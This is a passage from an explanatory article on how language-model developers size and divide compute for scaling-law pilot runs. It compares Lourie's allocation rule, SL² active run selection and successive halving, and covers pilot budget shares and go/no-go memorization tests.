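Then there is the assumption that the pilots lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, which requires the developer to know the irreducible loss. If the developer has to estimate how much the curve bends, the second size is no longer unimportant. Fitting a parabola to the same four points changes the leverages to 0.75, −1.25, −0.75 and 2.25, and one badly tuned run at the second size could then ruin the forecast. The next table applies the rule to this case and to a more distant target, with the same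 costs, spread and budget:

| Forecast | Runs, smallest size to largest | Share of compute at the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, target 1 step beyond | 63, 1, 10, 8 | 69% |
| Straight line, target 4 steps beyond | 68, 16, 9, 7 | 63% |
| Parabola, target 1 step beyond | 44, 28, 8, 7 | 62% |

In all three cases, the developer should use roughly two thirds of the compute for seven or eight runs at the largest size, and do several dozen runs at the smallest. Only the number of runs at the second size changes much between the cases. Those runs take little compute, so a developer who is unsure about the shape of the curve should do a few dozen of them anyway.

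Allowing for a wrong guess about γ also takes little extra compute at the smallest size. If γ were 3 there instead of 2, the rule would give about 98 runs, which adds only 35 units of compute. Lourie and colleagues suggest assuming values of γ at first and checking them afterwards from how the error fell during the search.

Adding more runs at the largest size can't correct a fault that all of them share. If their leverage is 1, the error this fault causes in their results carries over to the forecast in full. Choshen and colleagues advise training models at more sizes, which gives some protection.

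### Choosing one run at a time

Lourie's rule fixes the whole plan before training starts, so the developer cannot react to what the first runs show. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, a different team from the one behind *(Mis)Fitting*, propose a method called SL² that chooses each run in the light of the results so far. The developer supplies a list of possible runs with their costs, the formula of the scaling law, and the large models whose losses the law should predict. A program then goes through these steps:

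1. It starts with the cheapest runs, about 2.5 for each constant in the law. A law with five constants needs 12 or 13.
2. It fits the law from 64 random starting points. With few data, different starting points often lead to different sets of constants that fit about equally well.
3. It groups the fits that make similar predictions for the target models, keeps the best one from each group, and gives more weight to those that match the data better.
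4. It measures the uncertainty at the target. One part comes from the range of constants around each fit that would match the data nearly as well, and the other from disagreement between the fits.
5. For each remaining run on the list, it calculates how much the result would be expected to reduce this uncertainty, and divides by the cost of the run raised to the power 0.4.
6. The developer does the run with the highest score, adds the result to the data and goes back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

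Raising compute to the power of 0.4 weakens the penalty on larger runs. A run that uses 100 times as much compute needs to reduce the uncertainty only 6.3 times as much to get the same score. With a power of 1, small runs that reveal little could be chosen too often.

Laws P and Q, the invented pair that almost coincide at sizes 1 to 8 but diverge at larger sizes, can illustrate how to choose among runs. In this example, the target is at size 8,192, the two fits are equally plausible, each measurement has a random error of about 0.01, and the only runs left to choose from are at sizes 8, 16 and 128. The table ignores the uncertainty around each fit.

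| Next run | Cost | Difference between P and Q | Expected reduction in disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 8 | 1 | 0.002 | 1% | 1 |
| Size 16 | 4 | 0.013 | 31% | 18 |
| Size 128 | 256 | 0.053 | 99% | 11 |

Another run at size 8 would use little compute, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it. The run at size 128 would nearly settle the choice between P and Q, but the run at size 16 scores higher because it uses much less compute. If P and Q remain equally plausible after the run at size 16, the program can still choose the largest run next.

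### Comparison with classical designs

Li and colleagues compared SL² with two standard statistical criteria for choosing experiments. A D-optimal design picks the run that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the law's constants, which can waste compute on constants that hardly affect the forecast. A V-optimal design picks the run that most reduces the uncertainty of predictions for the target models. This is also the aim of SL², but a V-optimal design starts from the single best fit so far, so it can choose badly if that fit is wrong.

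The team tested all the methods on eight tasks with 65 scaling laws between them. The tasks included predicting loss from learning rate and batch size, the mixture of training data, vocabulary size, and the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Every run on the lists already had a recorded result, which the program revealed only when a method chose that run.

The score was R² on the large target models, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average loss. The team counted anything below −1 as −1. The table averages the published scores over the eight tasks. The budgets are shares of the total compute for all the runs on the list. For two tasks whose runs used about the same compute, the budgets were instead 20%, 35% and 50%.

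| How the runs were chosen | 1% of full cost | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Many developers habitually start with the run that needs the least compute and work up, which gives worse forecasts at every budget than picking runs at random. The V-optimal design does almost as well as SL², so most of the improvement comes from choosing runs to improve the forecast at the target. Considering several fits adds only a little on average, but it can matter in individual cases. For one law relating loss to learning rate and batch size, SL² reached an R² of 0.71 within 5% of the compute, compared with 0.57 for the V-optimal design and 0.16 for the D-optimal one. When Li and colleagues removed each part of the uncertainty measure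 in turn, forecasts usually suffered more from losing the uncertainty around individual fits than from losing the disagreement between fits.

At 1% of the full budget, SL² failed on two tasks. One had only 36 runs, so 1% of the budget covered about a third of an average run, and every method got the lowest possible score. The other was the learning-rate task, whose laws have 20 constants on average. SL² scored −0.66 on it at 1% of the budget and only 0.22 at 10%. But in an example from this task that the team highlights, a law fitted with 1% of the budget predicted optimal settings for a 1-billion-parameter model that were close to the true optimum. A law that predicts losses poorly can therefore still be good enough for choosing hyperparameters.

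### When more data make the forecast worse

Fitting the law to every run on the list gave an average R² of 0.71, lower than the 0.79 that SL² reached with a fraction of them. Extra runs can make a forecast worse because the formula is only an approximation, and sometimes no single set of constants fits both the small runs and the large ones. Small runs take little compute, so there are many of them, and they can pull the curve towards small-scale behaviour and make it less accurate at the target scale.

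Leaving out the small runs is not a sufficient remedy. Li and colleagues also fitted each law to only the cheapest or only the most expensive half of the runs:

| Runs used in the fit | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Cheapest half | 0.32 |
| Most expensive half | 0.61 |
| All runs | 0.71 |
| Runs chosen by SL² | 0.79 |

The higher-compute half of the runs did better on average than the lower-compute half, but SL² beat the higher-compute half on six of the eight tasks while using much less compute. The small runs seem to help as long as they don't dominate the fit.

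These comparisons probably overstate how well all the formula-based methods work. For six of the tasks, the team used the ten formulas that already ranked highest for accuracy on a public benchmark, whereas a developer studying a new design might not know which formula to use. The team also excluded a task with U-shaped scaling because the available formulas fitted it poorly even with all the data.

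SL² also has the practical drawback of choosing one run at a time, so a developer with many processors would have to leave most of them idle or use them on other work. Each choice takes only about a second to calculate, but the run that follows may take hours or days. Li and colleagues list choosing runs in batches as future work.

### Stopping unpromising runs early

A developer can also save compute by stopping some runs early. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, adapt successive halving, a method engineers normally use to search for good hyperparameters. They start training models of many sizes and continue only those that seem likely to reach the lowest losses.

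Suppose a developer has 8 models and 24 units of compute. In the first round, each model gets 1 unit. The best four then get 2 more units each, for a total of 3, and the best two of those get 4 more each, for a total of 7. The developer keeps the losses of all eight models and fits the scaling law to the lowest loss that any model reached at each amount of compute.

Plain halving compares the models' current losses, which favours small models. A small model improves faster per unit of compute at first but levels off sooner, so the method can stop a large model just before it would have overtaken the others. Schram and colleagues therefore add a statistical model that predicts how each loss curve will continue. They prefer a Gaussian process that learns from all the curves together, so it can use the small models' curves, which have already begun to flatten, to predict when the larger models'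 curves will flatten. The developer keeps the models predicted to have the lowest losses when the budget runs out.

The team tested this on 90 loss curves from language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Dividing the compute equally among all the models gave a final best loss 0.7% to 11.5% higher, on average, than plain halving did. Predicting the curves lowered the best loss by a further 2.2% to 2.8% on average, excluding trials in which plain halving had already found the best model.

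The predictions did not clearly improve the scaling law. Schram and colleagues measured the area between each fitted law and a reference law fitted to fully trained models. For sets of 5, 10 and 20 models, plain halving came closer to the reference with a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, while halving with predictions came closer with ten times that budget. The differences were small compared with the variation between trials.

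### What the 98.7% saving means

Schram and colleagues report savings of up to 98.7%. That figure compares their smaller budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP needed to train all 20 models in the set to the end. The developer chooses the budget beforehand, so plain halving saves the same amount, as would any other method given that budget. The percentage doesn't show how much compute the method saves compared with a well-designed ladder, which wouldn't train every model to the end either.

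At that budget, however, the best model's loss was on average 0.59 higher than the best loss that full training would have reached, or 0.67 higher with plain halving. These were the largest gaps in the experiment. With ten times the compute, the saving fell to 92.9% and the gaps to 0.36 and 0.39. The fitted laws still stayed close to the reference, but the team compared them only between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Their formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it would predict too low a loss if extended far enough.

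In a separate test with artificial curves, they added the predicted continuations to the data before fitting the law. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the area between the fitted and true laws fell from 5.84 to 0.51. But they had generated those curves from a smooth formula, and real curves are noisier.

Halving relies on losses falling steadily and on loss curves having similar shapes across model sizes. A temporary spike in the loss at the end of a round could eliminate a good model. Each run that stops early also needs its own cooldown, or its loss will be too high, and these cooldowns take some extra compute.

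### Which method fits which developer

The three methods make different decisions and need different information beforehand:

| | Lourie's rule | SL² | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | How many runs to do at each size | Which run to do next | How long to train each model |
| Timing | Before any training | After every run | After every round |
| Information needed | Run costs, leverages, γ and spread at each size | Run costs, target models, formula of the law | Model sizes and total budget |
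| Runs at the same time | All | One | All models in a round |
| Evidence | None yet | Recorded runs for 65 laws | 90 loss curves up to 1.5 billion parameters |

Lourie's rule suits a developer tuning a new design from scratch, since poor tuning is likely to be the main source of error. SL² assumes that each run on the list already gives a useful measurement. If the list contains one badly tuned run per size, choosing well among them won't make up for the lack of tuning. SL² is more helpful when the law depends on several quantities, such as model size, vocabulary and data, because it's hard to see which combination would be most informative.

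Plain successive halving needs the least information, but it is also the least directly connected to the forecast. It searches for the model with the lowest loss within the pilot budget and produces the scaling law only as a by-product. Schram and colleagues chose this goal because judging the law directly would require a reference law that the developer doesn't have.

A developer could combine the methods, for example by using halving to stop bad configurations within each size and so reduce the compute needed for a useful run in Lourie's rule. None of the three papers tests this.

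### Keeping compute for a check

All three methods fail if the loss curve changes in a way that the pilots don't show. Lourie's rule divides the runs on the assumption that the same line continues to the target. The Gaussian process in successive halving learns the shape of the curves from the models in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SL² may be unreliable if an abrupt change is neither visible in the pilots nor included in the formula.

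SL² may even make the developer more confident in such a case. It measures how much different fits of the same formula differ, and these differences shrink as data accumulate. If the formula has no break, none of the fits will predict one, and the estimated uncertainty at the target can become very small while the forecast is badly wrong. If the break is as sharp as the one in the earlier example, no division of runs among the smaller sizes would reveal it.

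The developer can guard against this by keeping part of the pilot budget for one run larger than any in the fit and comparing its loss with the forecast. In the four-size example, a run at the next size would use 256 units, about a third of the budget. The remaining compute would cover roughly 34, 1, 7 and 5 runs, and the bound on the tuning error would double from 3.8% to 7.6% of the spread. If the spread is a tenth of the reducible loss, the bound would rise from about 0.4% to 0.8% of that loss. This modest increase is worth accepting to test the assumption on which the whole forecast rests, although the test can only detect changes that begin before the size of the check run.

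## How much of the total budget should go to pilots rather than to the final run?

Methods for dividing a pilot budget assume that its size is already fixed. To choose the size, a developer has to weigh the benefit of further pilots against the loss from making the final run smaller.

### What developers do in practice

AI companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For OpenAI, they used an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, including about $500 million for the final runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute.

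Other researchers have studied particular models:

- Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.
- Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, had done the same for earlier OLMo models of up to 13 billion parameters.
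- López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai.
- Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2.

| Developer or model | Unit | Share used by final runs |
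|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Earlier OLMo models | Energy | 67% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | Under 4% |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | Compute | 25% to 83%, median 45% |

The company figures are rough. Epoch AI relied on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, and leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the company's final-run share to about 12%.

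Shares of spending also understate how much of the arithmetic takes place in final runs. Experiments keep processors less busy, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs' share of the operations would be about 17.5% rather than 9.6%. (Morrison and colleagues expect lower utilization to widen the gap between experiments and final runs, but it would narrow it.)

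The final run's share of the budget has probably been shrinking. In the Olmo 3 study, Morrison and colleagues report that development grew from about 50% of total compute to 82.2%. The first figure should be a third, because the earlier study found that development used half as much energy as final training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and more than 91% for every post-training stage. At OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

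### How much of this is forecasting

A minority of this compute went to pilots, meaning small runs that forecast a larger one. The rest includes basic research, synthetic training data, failed runs, models the company never released, and experiments run later to support a publication. For Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues separate open-ended research from structured development, such as hyperparameter searches and scaling-law experiments. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablation and safety studies 11%.

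Development runs aren't always small, either. About 70% of the development cost of the earlier OLMo models came from work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the largest in the series. Scaling-law experiments were only one part of the development work. The ladder of small models that Bhagia and colleagues used to forecast a 7B and a 13B model took less than 1% of the two models' combined compute.

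Other forecasting experiments also used little compute. Porian and colleagues used about 0.06% of the target's compute, and Gadre and colleagues used about 5%. Final runs reportedly take only 10% of a company's R&D compute, but these small shares suggest that forecasting doesn't account for all of the other 90%.

The amount of experimentation depends heavily on how much the developer already knows. Moshi's language-model component followed a standard design, and its final run took 15.5% of the compute for that component. The main speech model was new, and its final pretraining run took 3.9% of the compute for that stage. Kyutai then adapted the speech model to generate training data. This second version needed far fewer experiments, and its final run took 10.6% of post-training compute, compared with 0.9% for the first version.

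Denain and Wu consider whether the same applies to whole companies. A company behind the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

### The cost of a smaller final run

With less compute, the developer trains a smaller model on less text. The scaling law gives the resulting increase in loss. If the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the reducible loss follows a power law, for which Lourie and colleagues give the exponent:

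reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

This follows from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. When compute C is split optimally between parameters N and training tokens, N grows as C^(β/(α + β)), so the term A/Nᵅ shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α + β)). The token term shrinks at the same rate.

Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give a compute exponent of −0.154. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with 0.3478 and 0.3658, gives −0.178, which makes lost compute slightly more costly. If a share s of the budget goes to pilots, the reducible loss rises by a factor of (1 − s) to the power of the exponent. The last column applies the refit to a budget equal to Chinchilla's, where the total loss is about 1.97:

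| Share of budget for pilots | Rise in reducible loss, Hoffmann | Rise in reducible loss, refit | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.003 |
| 25% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 0.008 |
| 50% | 11% | 13% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 42% | 51% | 0.08 |

Giving a few percent of the budget to pilots barely raises the final model's total loss, and giving them half raises it by only about 1%. Beyond that, the loss rises steeply because each further percentage point takes a larger fraction of what remains for the final run.

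### What the pilots have to find

Pilots pay for themselves if they improve the final run by more than its smaller size harms it. This can be expressed in compute, without using the exponent. Suppose the pilots lead to a recipe that reaches any given loss with 1/m of the compute. The developer comes out ahead if

(1 − s)·m > 1

Pilots that take 10% of the budget have to make the final run at least 11% more efficient to be worth running. At 50% they have to double its efficiency, and at 90% increase it tenfold.

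Some gains from choosing the model size well are about this large. Czech and colleagues estimated that a better split between parameters and tokens would have saved 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, so pilots could have used up to that much to find the split without a net loss. Larger mistakes waste much more compute. Under the refitted law, a model four times too large for Chinchilla's budget, trained on a quarter of the tokens, would reach a loss that a well-proportioned model could reach with little more than half the compute. A developer could have used nearly half the budget to avoid that mistake, and Porian and colleagues needed far less than 1%.

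Choosing better data can help even more. Wang and colleagues found that using poorly designed pilots to choose a dataset could leave the loss of target models with up to 1 billion parameters more than 0.25 higher than with the best available dataset. Under the refitted law, halving the compute for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.09. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different test texts. It also assumes that better pilots would have found the best dataset, when they would only have made that more likely.

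These gains level off as the pilot budget grows. Once the developer has found a good dataset and good hyperparameters, further runs mostly confirm those choices.

### Choosing a share

None of the three methods for dividing a pilot budget gives a rule for how large that budget should be. SL², the method of Li and colleagues, approaches its best results with about 10% of the compute needed to run every pilot on a list, so this figure is not a recommendation to spend 10% of the total budget on pilots.

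A simple model can still show what the answer depends on. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of decisions between datasets rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pilot compute. Suppose, then, that every doubling of the pilot budget leads to choices that lower the final run's reducible loss by the same small percentage, g. At a share s, a slightly larger share, s + ds, lowers the loss by (g/0.693)·ds/s, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It also raises the loss by 0.178·ds/(1 − s), because the final run is smaller. The best share is where the two are equal:

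s = g / (g + 0.124)

| Gain from each doubling of the pilot budget | Best share for pilots |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 29% |

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured g for a large language model. The gain from each doubling would also shrink eventually, which would favour a smaller share. But a developer doesn't need to find the best share exactly. If the best share is 3.9%, using half or twice as much raises the reducible loss by only about 0.1% to 0.25%.

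The model also suggests that lowering the next model's loss can't fully explain how much of their compute large companies use on experiments. For 80% to be the best share, every doubling of the pilot budget would have to cut the reducible loss by more than a third. Companies that use this much compute on experiments presumably expect the results to help with several later models, or to add abilities that pretraining loss does not measure.

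The right percentage varies between developers. A team training a familiar design can expect a small gain from each doubling of pilot compute, while a team with a new design or an untested dataset can expect a larger one. Tuning four small model sizes takes about the same compute whether the final run is large or small, so these pilots take a smaller share of a larger budget. If a developer can reuse the results for several final runs, it makes sense to compare the pilots' compute with the total for all of those runs.

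### When a pilot is a yes-or-no test

Some pilots are meant to show whether the final run should go ahead at all. The developer may suspect that the model will have a disqualifying property, such as the ability to recite private data. A pilot of this kind is worth running if

q·r·W > P + (1 − q)·f·A

- q is the chance, before the pilot, that the final model would have the property.
- r is the recall, the chance that the pilot reveals the property if it is there.
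- W is the loss that the developer avoids by finding out before the final run.
- P is the cost of the pilot.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the pilot signals the property when the final model would not have it.
- A is the cost of a false alarm, such as a delay or the loss of useful data.

The left side is the average loss avoided. The right side is the cost of the pilot plus the average cost of false alarms.

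In an invented example, the final run uses 100 units of compute and the pilot uses 12. The chance of the property is 20%, and the pilot detects it 55% of the time with no false alarms. If the developer would lose only the compute of the final run, W is 100, and the pilot avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 0.55 × 100 = 11 units. The pilot uses 12, so it isn't worth running. If a failed final run would also delay a product and leave customers without a model, W might be 300. The pilot would then avoid an average loss of 33 and clearly be worth running. It breaks even when W is about 109.

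False alarms raise the threshold. If the pilot wrongly signals a problem 10% of the time and each false alarm wastes 50 units, the right side rises from 12 to 16, and W must be at least 145.

A clean result from this pilot lowers the risk of the property only from 20% to about 10%. Out of 100 such projects, 20 would have the property, and the pilot would catch 11 of them. It would give a clean result for the other 9 and for the 80 projects without the property, so 9 of the 89 projects with clean results would have it. Repeating the pilot may not lower the risk much further, because a second small model is likely to miss the same cases.

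A larger pilot catches more but costs more. The next table keeps the 20% risk and leaves out false alarms. The costs and recall figures are rounded from the Pythia memorization experiment, and the last three columns give the average loss avoided minus the cost of the pilot:

| Cost of pilot | Recall | Net gain, W = 100 | Net gain, W = 300 | Net gain, W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 5 | 21 | 77 |
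| 12 | 55% | −1 | 21 | 98 |
| 23 | 66% | −10 | 17 | 109 |
| 58 | 80% | −42 | −10 | 102 |

When the only possible loss is the final run's compute, only the smallest pilot is worth running, even though it misses most cases. Larger pilots become worthwhile as the possible loss grows.

The Pythia figures need adjustment before a developer can use them in a real decision, because they measure recall per text and the rule uses recall per project. Suppose the final model would memorize five private passages and the pilot has a 55% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one is 98%, which may be enough to make the developer clean the whole dataset. The chance of catching all five is only 5%, so if the developer deletes just the flagged passages, the final model will almost certainly still recite some private data. In practice, the pilot would tend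 to catch or miss similar passages together, which would bring both figures closer to 55%.

### Stopping the final run early

Developers can also use a checkpoint of the final run as a pilot. Testing the checkpoint takes little compute, and training continues if the result is good, whereas a separate pilot uses extra compute whatever the result.

The earlier a test gives a warning, the more compute the developer saves. Stopping a run at 15% of its length saves 85% of the compute, stopping at 50% saves half, and stopping at 85% saves only 15%. But later checkpoints resemble the finished model more closely, so tests on them miss less. The example below again assumes a 20% risk and a final run that uses 100 units of compute. Its recall figures are close to those of the checkpoints in the Pythia experiment.

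| Test after | Compute saved by stopping | Recall | Average saving per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the run | 85 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 85% | 15 | 90% | 2.7 |

The early test saves the most on average despite its low recall. Testing at all three points saves about 10.8 units if the later tests catch everything the earlier ones would have caught. The separate pilot in the earlier example avoided a similar loss, 11 units, but used 12. If only the final run's compute matters, starting the run and testing it early is better than doing that pilot first.

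Failures need not take much compute, judging by Kyutai's logs. Of the 3,534 runs that López-Rauhut and colleagues analysed, 1,472 failed, but these took only about a tenth of the compute, and just four used more than one GPU-year. Many of the failed runs would have been small even if they had finished, so the figures don't show how much compute early stopping saved.

Stopping the final run early isn't a full substitute for pilots, since a checkpoint comes too late for choices such as the model's size and can't show the effect of data the model hasn't read yet. If a pilot reveals the fault beforehand, the developer can correct the recipe and still use the whole final budget. If the developer instead stops the final run at 50%, only half of that budget is left, and by the refitted law a new run with half the compute would have 13% more reducible loss than a run with the full budget.

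Some properties appear only in post-training, after the part of the run that uses the most compute. A developer who holds back a finished model avoids the harm of releasing it but does not recover the compute used to train it.

That compute isn't necessarily wasted, because the developer may be able to keep the base model and repeat only the later training. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues measured 1.12 million GPU-hours for the base shared with its sister model, and about 97,000 for the rest of its post-training. Repeating only the rest of the post-training would take about 8% of the compute for the whole model. In the go or no-go rule, W is therefore much smaller for a fault that better post-training can remove than for one that requires a new base model, and the developer should be willing to spend much less compute on a pilot to detect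 the first kind of fault.
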